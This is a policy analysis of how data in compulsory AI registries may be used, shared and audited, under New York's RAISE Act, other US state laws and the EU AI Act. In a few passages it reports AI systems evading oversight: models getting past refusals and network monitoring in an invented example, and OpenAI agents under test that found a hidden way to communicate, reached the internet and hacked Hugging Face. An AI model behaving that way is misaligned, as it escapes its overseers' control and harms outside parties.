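# Limits on the use, sharing and audit of data in compulsory registries of AI systems

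## What a compulsory AI registry holds and how its data could be misused

A compulsory AI registry is a record, kept by or for a public authority, to which developers or users of AI systems must by law submit information. The person or company that must submit it is the registrant. An entry may describe the company, a model, the risks the company has found in it, or a training run, meaning the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. China announced a national registry of algorithms in 2021. The European Union's AI Act provides for a registry of "high-risk" systems. New York requires the largest developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

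Officials want the information in a registry because hardly anyone outside the companies has it. Other people, including some in government, want it for the same reason. So a registry law has to settle who may read the entries, what they may do with them, and how to detect unauthorized use.

Software engineers also use the phrase "model registry" for a private database where a developer stores its trained models and compares training runs. Convergence Analysis, a research group, distinguishes the two meanings in its 2024 review of AI regulation. A company decides what goes into its private registry, which employees can open it and when to delete a record, but it decides none of these things once it has filed the same facts with a government.

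A licence differs from registration. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) explains that a licence determines who may carry on an activity, applies before a product reaches the market, and comes with a means of taking the product off the market later. In theory, a registrant only has to report, but the difference can become quite small once a law attaches penalties to the report.

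### Why governments want one

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argued for registries on the grounds that policymakers knew about large models only what the companies chose to tell them. It proposed that each country register models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Developers would disclose in confidence each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and its data files. Officials could then enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and would learn enough about the technology to write better ones.

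Two of their clauses would together let an authority take a model off the market by deleting its registry entry, a power that normally belongs to a licensing body. One would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and the other would include de-registration among the penalties for an inadequate or deceptive filing. From the start, Hadfield and her co-authors also expected the registry to separate "good guys" from developers who did not register and might deserve a closer look from law enforcement.

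The argument has since shifted from general ignorance to specific dangers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report (Ziosi et al., 2026), notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and that governments risk acting on too little evidence or acting too late. California's frontier AI law is meant to produce that evidence by making developers disclose it. The list of proposed disclosures is also growing. In October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

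### The 2024 proposal

McKernon and Glasser wrote their plan with Deric Cheng and Gillian Hadfield, and in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. It therefore develops the 2023 essay, and one should not count the two as independent opinions. (Hadfield had advised OpenAI since 2018, and Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, so neither document comes from people hostile to the industry.)

A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it if the model passed any of several thresholds: 10^26 computing operations in training, 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, or 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) active while it runs. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations would apply to models built for, or shown to be capable in, areas such as biological weapons or cyber-attack. The entry would cover the company's identity and contact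 details, how much of the model is open to the public, its size, its training compute, the amount and type of its training data, an outline of its architecture, some facts about hardware, security measures, test results, intended functions, and monitoring after release. Developers would confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

McKernon and colleagues apply a rule of minimal collection to these fields, under which a registry should ask only for information that it clearly needs for its stated goals. They advise against collecting the locations of data centres because saboteurs and spies could use them, while officials would get no clear, immediate benefit. They cite the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. They also leave out the sources of training data, but largely because developers would resist, so this omission is likely to last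 only about as long as the resistance does. They mention tracking provenance and copyright as something a registry could take on later.

Access would "initially" be limited to approved individuals within the government. The public would get only a search page showing whether a given developer had registered a given model. Businesses would need that page because the plan would require them to check that the models they use are registered.

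### Does such a purpose limit anything?

McKernon and colleagues write that they do not intend the registry as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They then list measures it could make possible: licensing, limits on who may use the strongest models, mandatory off-switches, compulsory impact assessments, outside evaluations, and government audits of particular laboratories. Convergence Analysis, which published McKernon and Cheng's earlier work on AI regulation, more bluntly describes registries in its own review as a tool for governments "to proactively enforce long-term control over AI development".

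The paper's answer is to keep licensing out of the registry and add new rules only where evidence shows a need, so each item on the list would require its own law and its own public argument. That is a good answer for new duties on developers, but a much weaker one for new uses of data they have already handed over. A licensing scheme needs a statute, but letting another department read an existing file may need only a memo, unless the registry law forbids it.

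One way to test a registry's stated purpose is to look for an official use that it would rule out. The 2024 plan has four goals: monitoring the technology, enforcing the law, enabling new regulation and building expertise in government. An official who sold an entry to a rival firm would clearly be acting outside all four, but one who searched the entries for export violations or used them to draft a ban would be acting within them. It is hard to find anything a government might want to do as a government that these goals exclude. The stated purpose slightly limits what the registry can collect, as the data-centre example shows, but puts almost no limit on how the government can use the data.

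European data protection law has a stricter rule, called purpose limitation. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, divided it into two parts: the collector must have "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes, and must not process the data further in a way incompatible with them. A new purpose may be compatible, but someone has to assess whether it is. *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2013), a law firm's digest of the Working Party's opinion, repeats its advice to avoid generic labels such as "IT-security" and "further research" and to break general purposes into smaller ones. "Enabling new regulation" seems similarly generic. A purpose specific enough to bind someone would be closer to "reaching the developer within a day of a serious incident", because it implies which fields officials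 need and which officials need them.

The European principle protects personal data, but most of a registry entry is about a company. Lawmakers who want the same protection for compute figures have to write it into the registry law.

Function creep is the gradual or sudden use of a data system for purposes other than those an authority set it up for. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it more narrowly, in an abstract that The Living Library reposted, as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The word "imperceptibly" matters because people can't contest a change they haven't noticed. But the broader definition is safer for anyone designing a registry, since a government can also change a registry's use suddenly and openly.

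### Who else gets the data

A recipient is any person or body, inside or outside government, to whom an authority discloses registry data. Onward sharing occurs when a recipient passes the data to another person or body. In one chapter, the 2024 plan would limit access to approved officials. In others, it aims for different agencies to work from the same information and for governments to share it quickly across borders in an emergency. Each of these aims may be sensible, but an official in a second country answers to that country's rules and is not bound by the first government's promise to the registrant unless that promise is written into an agreement.

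A disclosure exemption removes records from public access under freedom-of-information law. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes one in a frontier AI bill. Amendments exempted risk assessments of models for internal use from public disclosure and had developers send summaries confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such an exemption prevents a competitor from obtaining the records through a public records request, but does not by itself prevent a prosecutor elsewhere in government from obtaining them.

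People can also take what they know of the data with them when they change jobs. Among the writers and advisers of *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi lists one who has since joined that same California office, one who has joined Anthropic and one who has joined OpenAI. Such moves are ordinary in a small field and are no sign of wrongdoing, but they mean that a duty of confidentiality has to continue after someone leaves the job.

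### One entry, field by field

The following entry and the company in it, Larkmoor, are invented. The entry describes a training run still under way, earlier than the 2024 plan would require. McKernon and colleagues ask for registration before public release, though they think governments should eventually gain insight into models during development.

| Field | Larkmoor's entry | Advice in the 2024 plan |
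|---|---|---|
| Compute | Run began 1 February; 3 × 10^26 operations planned on 5 × 10^13 tokens; cluster capacity 10^20 operations per second | Collect training compute, tokens and capacity |
| Data-centre location | Street address, hall number, power supplier | Do not collect |
| Security measures | Encrypted weights; two approvals for any copy; new network monitoring due in June | Collect a description |
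| Test results | Unfinished model completes 4 of 10 simulated break-ins; one method of getting round its refusals still works | Collect results of tests the developer has run |
| Named contacts | Security lead's name and mobile number | Collect phone, email and emergency contact; executives' names optional |

Of the five fields, compute is the one a competitor would most like to have. Dividing the planned operations by the cluster's capacity gives three million seconds, or about 35 days at full speed. Clusters run below full speed, and at 40 percent the run would take about 87 days and end in late April. The competitor would then know roughly when to bring forward its own release. It could also estimate the model's size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Larkmoor's model has around 10^12 active parameters. The 2024 plan would allow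 errors of 10 percent in compute and 5 percent in tokens, which would still give the size to within about 16 percent if the rule of thumb holds. Removing model size from the form would therefore hide very little. To keep collection minimal, reviewers have to consider what the fields reveal together, which they will miss if they check each field separately.

A foreign intelligence service would use the same numbers to measure a rival country's progress in AI. A prosecutor might compare them with what Larkmoor had told its investors. A government that wanted to force AI companies to obey it would have a list of them in order of size.

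The risks of recording a data centre's location mostly involve physical force. A saboteur learns where to go, a foreign intelligence service learns which town to recruit in, and a prosecutor learns where to send a search warrant, perhaps in a case unrelated to AI safety. Big data centres are hard to hide, so the address alone may not be much of a secret, but the registry entry also links the building to a particular training run. Leaving out the address only partly helps. McKernon and colleagues would still have developers name their cloud provider and, less firmly, report the number and type of their chips, and few sites can hold a cluster of this size.

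A hostile government could use the address to find where to cut the power. Switching off AI models is no longer hypothetical. TechCentral's July 2026 article *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the shutdown of the model Claude Fable 5 a month earlier as a demonstration that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight.

The security field could help a thief steal the model's weights, the file of trained parameters that for most purposes is the model. Larkmoor's entry shows which obstacles to expect and that monitoring will be poor until June. A patient foreign intelligence service could use the same information. After a theft, a prosecutor or plaintiff could also use the entry to prove that the company knew about the gap. The 2024 plan suggests that governments adopt a standard framework for rating the security of AI developers, such as the research institute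 RAND's levels for protecting weights. The registry could then hold only a rating, while the description stayed at the company, where an inspector could read it.

Test results are a harder case, because the details a safety official needs are also the dangerous ones. Under the 2024 plan, developers would report successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards and, where possible, results for individual test items. A criminal who read Larkmoor's entry would learn that the model was worth stealing and that one way past its refusals still worked. A competitor could leak the failures to the press. A hostile government could cite them as a respectable reason to ban the model or demand a copy.

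A prosecutor's use of the entry creates a subtler problem. If Larkmoor's model were later involved in a real break-in, the entry would show that the company had known of the risk. Using it as evidence may be quite right in a particular case. But McKernon and colleagues would not require any specific test, only the results of tests that a developer has chosen to run, so a developer that tests less has less to report. If prosecutors could freely use the results in unrelated cases, developers would have even more reason not to test, and the registry would receive worse information for its intended purpose.

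The same worry applies to training data, which Larkmoor's entry covers only by amount. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that developers became secretive about their data to gain a competitive advantage and to skirt liability. A field listing sources would therefore interest both rivals and copyright lawyers. Whether the lawyers' use would count as misuse is a political choice, and some people would say that helping them is a good reason to have the field. If that is one of its purposes, the law should state it openly instead of leaving lawyers to find the data another way.

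The contact field is the shortest, but it identifies a person who can be targeted, such as the security lead. A thief can call her and pretend to be from the registry. A competitor can offer her a job. A foreign intelligence service can look for debts, or relatives within its reach, that it could use to pressure her. A prosecutor can call her as a witness or charge her. A hostile government can detain her, even if a different government collected her name. The German occupiers of the Netherlands, for example, used a population register that existed before they arrived.

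### Company data and personal data

Most of Larkmoor's entry is company data, and its misuse would mainly hurt the company financially, through a lost lead over competitors, a stolen model or a weaker position in a lawsuit. Courts can put a price on some of these losses. The data also loses value over time, and Larkmoor's compute figures will be worth little once a later generation of models has overtaken the current one.

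The security lead's employer put her name on the form, possibly without giving her a say, and she can't replace her identity as a company replaces a model. Damages paid afterwards would be little help if she were jailed. A retention limit, a rule on how long an authority may keep data before deleting it, therefore matters more for her name than for the compute figures, and the two fields could have different limits. The 2024 plan includes a status for models no longer on the market, which suggests that the registry would keep entries after the products are withdrawn.

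The categories overlap. A small developer's registered address may be somebody's home. A list of staff with access to the weights is a security record and also, as McKernon and colleagues point out when they discuss hazardous information, a list of people whom someone might target. A personal detail can expose company secrets if it helps a thief impersonate the right employee. Some company data can also be used to harm people who have no connection with the company. If a thief uses Larkmoor's security entry to steal a model that can break into networks, the victims are the owners of those networks. Trade-secret law would treat that leak as a commercial loss and so greatly understate the harm.

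### Two meanings of audit

When people in AI policy call for audits, they nearly always mean compliance audits, which check whether a registrant's own conduct and submissions meet the law. Such an audit might check whether Larkmoor really used 3 × 10^26 operations, or whether the encryption is in place. According to The Paypers, Illinois will require independent audits of this kind from 2027.

An access audit checks how officials and other recipients used the registry. It depends on an access log, which records who consulted which entry, when and for what stated reason. If someone at the registry opened Larkmoor's entry eleven times in the week before a competitor changed its release date, only an access audit would detect it, because checking Larkmoor itself would not show who had opened its entry.

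A law can set detailed checks on developers without tracking how officials use the registry. McKernon and colleagues discuss fines for developers, accuracy margins for their figures and possible government audits of their laboratories. They also suggest that governments might record who has access to models with serious chemical, biological or nuclear risks. For the officials who read the registry, they propose approval, duties of confidentiality and protection against attack, but no record of which entries each official opened.

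## What American laws say about use, recipients and audit

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same imbalance. It sets detailed deadlines and fines for developers but has only a few lines on what officials may do with the filings. Those lines matter well outside New York, because the Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state.

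Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the whole article with one closer to California's law. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

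### What companies must file

Under the Act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but only large ones must register and submit regular risk summaries.

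The registration statement contains surprisingly little information. As Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out in full, a company must give its names, its main address and New York offices, its owners, and three people whom officials can contact. Of the five fields in Larkmoor's invented entry, the statement includes only the named contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50 percent or more, and will often have none.

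DIGIT can add items to the form at any time without a vote of the legislature, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". For example, it could add training compute next year.

Even the thin version reveals some information about developers. DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have registered, and a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. If Larkmoor were added to the list, its rivals could therefore learn that it had begun such a run.

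An incident report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The company has 72 hours to send it. Such reports should be rare. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

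The risk summaries will come far more often. Every three months, unless it agrees another schedule with DIGIT, a large developer must summarise any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Because these summaries are both the most routine filings and the most sensitive, any weakness in the rules on them will matter more than a weakness elsewhere.

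### No clause on permitted uses

The Act does not limit the use of a filing to any particular purpose. The nearest thing to a limit is the legislature's statement of intent in the amending bill, which the New York State Senate publishes. Lawmakers write there that the government and the public need "timely and accurate information", and that incident reports help the government monitor dangerous capabilities. An official could cite those aims to justify almost any use. A court might use them to interpret an unclear clause on use, but the Act has no such clause.

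The Act's forwarding clause names only one recipient, the Attorney General, to whom DIGIT "shall consider" sending reports and summaries. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new AI unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Those investigations can rest on many other laws. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists New York's data-security statute, the federal law against computer hacking, and the office's broad civil powers.

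Suppose Larkmoor's summary for the first quarter records that an internal model got past its network monitoring, which will stay weak until June. DIGIT forwards the summary, and a lawyer in the Attorney General's office uses it to open a data-security case about customer records. The Act does not forbid this. Many New Yorkers would approve, and they would have a point if the records were exposed. But Larkmoor writes the summary itself, and it could respond by having its lawyers cut the next one down to a page. It could not lie, because the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

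An early New York State Senate print of the bill would have given the Attorney General more direct access to the data. Developers would have sent her a redacted copy of their safety protocols and shown her the unredacted version on request. Under the final law, the sensitive summaries go first to a regulator, which decides whether to pass them on. This is an improvement, though the law gives the regulator little guidance on that decision.

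### Access inside DIGIT and forwarding outside it

The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the official text of section 1422, has one clause on access. DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to reports about internal use to "personnel authorized to know the information", and to protect those reports from unauthorized access. The clause covers the risk summaries and presumably incident reports involving internal use, but not registration statements or reports of incidents with released models. The Act does not specify who authorises the personnel or what they need the information for, so a department could authorise half its staff and still comply with the text.

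A separate and much looser clause lets DIGIT forward incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The Act gives some factors to weigh, such as severity and the need to coordinate, but introduces them with the phrase "for example and without limitation". Section 1420 defines sixteen terms, but not "governmental entity". On any ordinary reading, the term would cover a federal agency, a county sheriff or another state's regulator, and it might cover a foreign ministry. American tax law, by contrast, makes returns confidential by default and lists the exceptions.

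The drafters could have written a firmer rule for the complete reports that DIGIT forwards to other agencies, as they did a few lines later for its anonymised annual report. When DIGIT forwards a complete report, it "may consider" risks to trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 2028 it must also send the governor and eight legislative leaders an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incident data, which "shall not" include anything that would compromise any of those four interests.

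In ordinary cases, the specific power to forward would probably prevail over the general duty to take reasonable precautions. But a company might persuade a judge that the duty limits forwarding in an extreme case, such as if DIGIT emailed a summary to an agency with no security at all. The company could argue that precautions are of little use if they end once the file is sent.

Narayan shows how broadly the existing wording could be read. He proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already operate, and he claims in his title that this needs no new legislation. If he is right, a summary written for one office in New York could reach regulators in 49 other states without a vote in any legislature. The platform may well be secure, but it would protect the report only in transit, and each state's own rules would apply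 after that.

Members of the public can also report incidents, and some of them will be employees. The Act sensibly does not require the reporting form to collect a name, but if an employee gives one anyway, no clause requires DIGIT to remove it before forwarding the report.

### Whether DIGIT can bind the recipients

No clause obliges a recipient to use a report only for the reason DIGIT sent it, or to keep it from a third agency. DIGIT could fix much of this by adopting rules to implement the Act, which section 1429 authorises it to do. Davis Wright Tremaine describe this rulemaking authority as broad. The section also lets DIGIT consider further requirements for reporting or publication. One example it gives is "sharing plans and protocols", but this is listed among the things developers might have to report or publish, so it seems to be another duty for companies rather than a limit on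 how agencies share reports.

DIGIT probably can't use a rule to give orders to the Attorney General, and it certainly can't give them to a police force in Ohio. But it could adopt a rule that it will forward a report only to an agency that has agreed in writing to a named purpose, a log, a deletion date and a ban on onward sharing. The Department of Financial Services has issued guidance on companies' duties, which tells them, for instance, to file each risk summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act: 2027 Requirements and Compliance Guide* (2026).

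Cost is a weak excuse for leaving out an access log. Large developers must share all direct and indirect costs of administering the Act, so the registrants whom the log protected would also pay for it.

A written agreement would be especially useful for the state's new AI research centre at Binghamton University, which will help DIGIT to review safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, and identifies a potential weakness in the programme, which is that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. DIGIT might try to address this by treating a state university as a governmental entity and sending it the summaries, which could improve the research considerably. However, section 1426 exempts New York universities from the Act to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, so the centre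 might not be bound by a rule made under the Act but would be bound by a signed agreement.

### What the public can request

Under section 1422(6), New York's freedom-of-information law does not apply to incident reports submitted to DIGIT or to reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The section does not exempt registration statements. DIGIT must leave the contacts' details out of the list it publishes, but the Act does not exempt those details from a records request. A company that wanted to keep them or its list of owners private would have to rely on the general exemptions in the freedom-of-information law.

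The owners are less protected, because contact details are the only part of the statement that DIGIT is barred from publishing with the list. It could therefore publish the shareholders' names. The public's interest in who controls these companies is a decent reason to do so. But someone who sold a 5 percent stake four years ago never agreed to appear in an AI registry, and the legislature should decide openly whether that person's name is public.

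Other agencies may also learn who the contacts are. Section 1428 makes the contacts responsible for inquiries from DIGIT "or other governmental entities", which makes sense only if those entities can identify them. The forwarding clause does not mention registration statements, so there may be no rule on sharing the contacts' names.

The exemption for risk summaries is poorly drafted. It refers to assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but companies file their summaries under section 1422. In the text published by the New York State Senate, section 1421 deals with frameworks and reports that companies post on their own websites. Exempting those from records requests would achieve nothing, because anyone can already read them.

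The cross-reference to section 1421 is probably a drafting error. The drafters were aligning the Act with California's, and copying a cross-reference from a statute with its sections in a different order would produce this kind of mistake, though the text alone can't prove that this happened. The clause can also be read in a way that works. Section 1421 requires a company's framework to describe how it assesses risk from internal use, so "pursuant to section 1421" may refer to the assessments rather than to where the company files the summary. A court would have good reason to prefer that reading, because DIGIT must provide a way to submit summaries "confidentially" and the literal reading would leave half of the exemption without effect.

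A newspaper's lawyer could still argue for the literal reading in good faith, though it would have an odd result. Section 1422(5) separately exempts "any report" that DIGIT has forwarded to another agency, so a summary might gain clear protection only after DIGIT had forwarded it. Even that is uncertain, because the same paragraph uses "reports" for incidents and "summaries" for risk assessments. Correcting one number in the statute would settle the question at less cost than a lawsuit.

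Warnings about the most serious incidents may have the least protection. If a company discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae notes that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report. The exemption covers reports submitted to DIGIT and reports that DIGIT forwards, but a warning that Larkmoor sends directly to a police department falls into neither category.

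All of these exemptions are also limited to New York's freedom-of-information law. If DIGIT sends a summary to a regulator in Texas, a Texan who asks that regulator for it does so under Texas law.

### Logs, deletion and misuse by officials

The Act does not require an access log. The portal's software may well record who opens each report, and one could argue that precautions without a log are not "reasonable", at least for reports about internal use. But nobody has to examine the log or tell a registrant what it contains. If DIGIT forwards a report, any log at DIGIT will not record who opens the forwarded copy.

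There is no deletion date either. Companies must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for at least five years, and the state has no maximum retention period for any of its records. A registrant renews its statement every two years, but no clause requires DIGIT to delete the old one. A former shareholder whose five years have run out would not appear in the new statement but would remain on file in the old one.

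Under the Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can add $1,000 for each day that a company fails to register or to correct false information. But the Act has no penalty for an official who reads a summary out of curiosity or passes it to a friend at a rival laboratory. Selling a report would presumably break other New York laws, and section 1424 preserves existing remedies, but it is less clear that these would cover casual misuse. A company can't sue under the Act itself, because section 1427 rules out a private right of action. Whether it could get compensation for a broken promise of confidentiality depends on other law.

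### California, Illinois and a possible federal law

Much of New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The amendments described in the California Assembly's analysis set up a similar channel for sending confidential summaries of internal-use risk to California's Office of Emergency Services.

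Larkmoor would therefore describe much the same dangers to two offices, and carelessness at either could expose its secrets. The different deadlines also make New York's rules on recipients more important. A company that reports an incident at each deadline will tell New York twelve days before it tells California, and during those days only New York's rules govern who else can be told.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
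|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent compliance audits | Not required | Not required | Required |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as central to all three laws. According to The Paypers, Illinois adds an outside audit. That audit checks the company, not the officials who read its file, and it gives another party access to the company's information. An auditor has to examine the company's controls and will usually learn more than any state office does from a summary. If the same firm audits Larkmoor's competitors, the firm's working papers could be worth more to a thief than the registry.

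Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those with the same core priorities, and reports that the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. New York has already prepared for federal rules by letting DIGIT accept a federal law, regulation or even a guidance document in place of its own incident-reporting rules. A company that chooses to follow the federal rules reports to the federal authorities and sends DIGIT a copy at the same time.

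To qualify, the federal rule must be about as strict as New York's or stricter, and its aim must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to protect the reports as well as New York's does. A company could therefore satisfy New York by filing the same document with a federal agency that had weaker confidentiality rules, and New York would still hold its own copy. A federal bill that closely copied the state laws would repeat this omission.

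### Subpoenas and lawsuits

A subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify, has a separate legal basis from freedom-of-information law. The RAISE Act's exemptions refer only to the freedom-of-information statute, so they give DIGIT no obvious ground for refusing a subpoena. They would help even less against a federal grand jury subpoena, because a state legislature can't create exemptions from federal criminal procedure.

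Private litigants can also obtain this information. A person injured by a model could not sue for a breach of the Act, but could bring an ordinary negligence claim and ask the judge to order production of the incident report and a year of risk summaries. The judge could limit who saw them, but the Act sets no standard for deciding when to do so. A plaintiff would argue, reasonably, that a summary showing what the company knew is the best evidence in the case.

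The plaintiff might not need DIGIT. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full version for five years. A lawyer can read the description on the company's website and learn what to ask for and that the full version still exists. This is a fair condition for letting companies redact their own documents. It also means that a court could still obtain Larkmoor's secrets even if the registry were perfectly secure.

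### Speed in an emergency

The case for wide discretion is serious and rests mostly on speed. A report might arrive on a Saturday night suggesting that a model has helped someone make a pathogen. DIGIT may need the health department, the FBI and an agency in another state, and nobody drawing up a list of recipients in 2026 would have thought of them all. If lawyers first had to negotiate an agreement with each one, people could die in the meantime.

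But the Act already has a faster route for an emergency like the one on that Saturday night, since the company itself must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. The power to forward also covers risk summaries, which can be months old when they arrive. Under the current guidance, an assessment that Larkmoor made on 1 January could reach DIGIT as late as 30 April, so taking another week to agree the terms on which the Attorney General receives it would rarely matter.

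It would sometimes matter, because a summary can be the first sign of an emergency. Narayan recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the Act had been in force, this might not have counted as a critical safety incident. Without a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, it would have qualified only under the narrow clause about deception. The state might first have read about it in a quarterly summary, due by 30 October. An official who read there that the agents still had a way onto the internet should be able to tell other agencies the same day.

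DIGIT's discretion over whether to send a report is therefore worth keeping, but it does not need to cover whether to record the sharing. Recording what was sent to whom, and why, takes a few minutes and can wait until the next working day. A standard notice attached to every report could state the permitted purpose, forbid onward sharing without DIGIT's consent and set a deletion date, and would not delay sharing. Agencies that share reports regularly could agree in advance to honour it. An agency without such an agreement might ignore the notice, but DIGIT would still know where the report had gone and could refuse to send that agency another.

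For New York's three main filings, the Act as it stands gives these answers:

| Question | Registration statement | Incident report | Quarterly risk summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | None | None | None |
| Access within DIGIT | No special limit | Authorised staff, if internal use was involved | Authorised staff |
| Other recipients | No clause on forwarding | Any governmental entity | Any governmental entity |
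| Limits on onward sharing | None | None | None |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Not under the Act | Yes | Probably, despite the cross-reference |
| Access log | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deletion date | None | None | None |
| Penalty for misuse by officials | None in the Act | None in the Act | None in the Act |

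## What European Union and Chinese rules say about use, recipients and audit

The European Union's AI Act has some of the limits that New York's law lacks, including a duty to delete data and, since July 2026, a clause that restricts some data to a single purpose. But few of these limits were written for the Act's registry. The Act also separates information of the kind that Larkmoor's invented entry held in one place. A mostly public database covers AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, while the developer of a general-purpose model keeps many technical facts about it until an official asks for them.

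### What goes into the EU database

In the Act's terms, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. The European Commission's *Article 49*, the official text with amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires a provider to register itself and each "high-risk" system before release. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. A provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, but it must still register the system, so that companies can't avoid the registry by classifying their own systems as lower risk.

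Public authorities must register their own use of these systems. Private deployers need not, although a recital reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71 EU Database for High-Risk AI Systems Listed in Annex III* says they should be able to do so voluntarily. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law. Courts use it to interpret the articles, but it creates no duties by itself.)

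Suppose Larkmoor builds a hiring program on its model and sells it to a city council. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists thirteen items for Larkmoor to file, such as the program's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and the instructions for use. None concerns training compute, data centres, security measures or test results. The council would add a summary of its assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights. A competitor would learn little from these filings beyond what it could learn from Larkmoor's sales staff.

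The form asks for little, so the EU can publish most of the entries. *Article 71* of the EU AI Act requires the public part to be easy to search and machine-readable. Because most entries are public, there is little left to leak. But nobody can limit what readers do with the published company data, and a foreign government can copy the whole public list as easily as a journalist can.

The people named in the entries are more exposed. Article 71 requires the names and contact details of those responsible for registering a system and has no clause keeping them off the public pages, whereas New York bars DIGIT from publishing its contacts' details. In the EU, purpose limitation applies to the names because the Commission is the database's controller, the body responsible under data protection law. The Commission could reasonably hide the phone numbers, and it has good reason to, because the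 EU's Court of Justice has already struck down open public access to registers of company owners.

Some entries do not go into the public part:

| Type of entry | Where the provider files it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk systems, and listed systems that the provider considers not high-risk | Public part of the EU database | Anyone |
| Law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control | Non-public part of the EU database | The Commission and designated national authorities |
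| High-risk systems in critical infrastructure | National register | Article 49 does not specify |
| Tests in real-world conditions | EU database | The Commission and market surveillance authorities, plus the public if the provider consents |

### Police and border systems

The Act limits who can read the police entries. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, each country must assign supervision of these systems to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions. Such a body exists to check on the police, so it is a safer keeper of the file than an interior ministry. The recital also limits each authority to its own country's section, so an official in one country could not browse entries on another country's border systems.

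The European Data Protection Supervisor seems to be missing from the list of those who can read the non-public part of the register. It oversees EU agencies, such as the border agency Frontex, which must register the systems they use. But Article 49 opens the non-public part only to the Commission and the *national* authorities, which Article 74 covers in a separate paragraph from the Supervisor. Article 78, on confidentiality, refers to both paragraphs, so the drafters could have included the Supervisor in Article 49 the same way. The Supervisor can probably get the same facts by asking the agencies, but on a literal reading it can't look them up.

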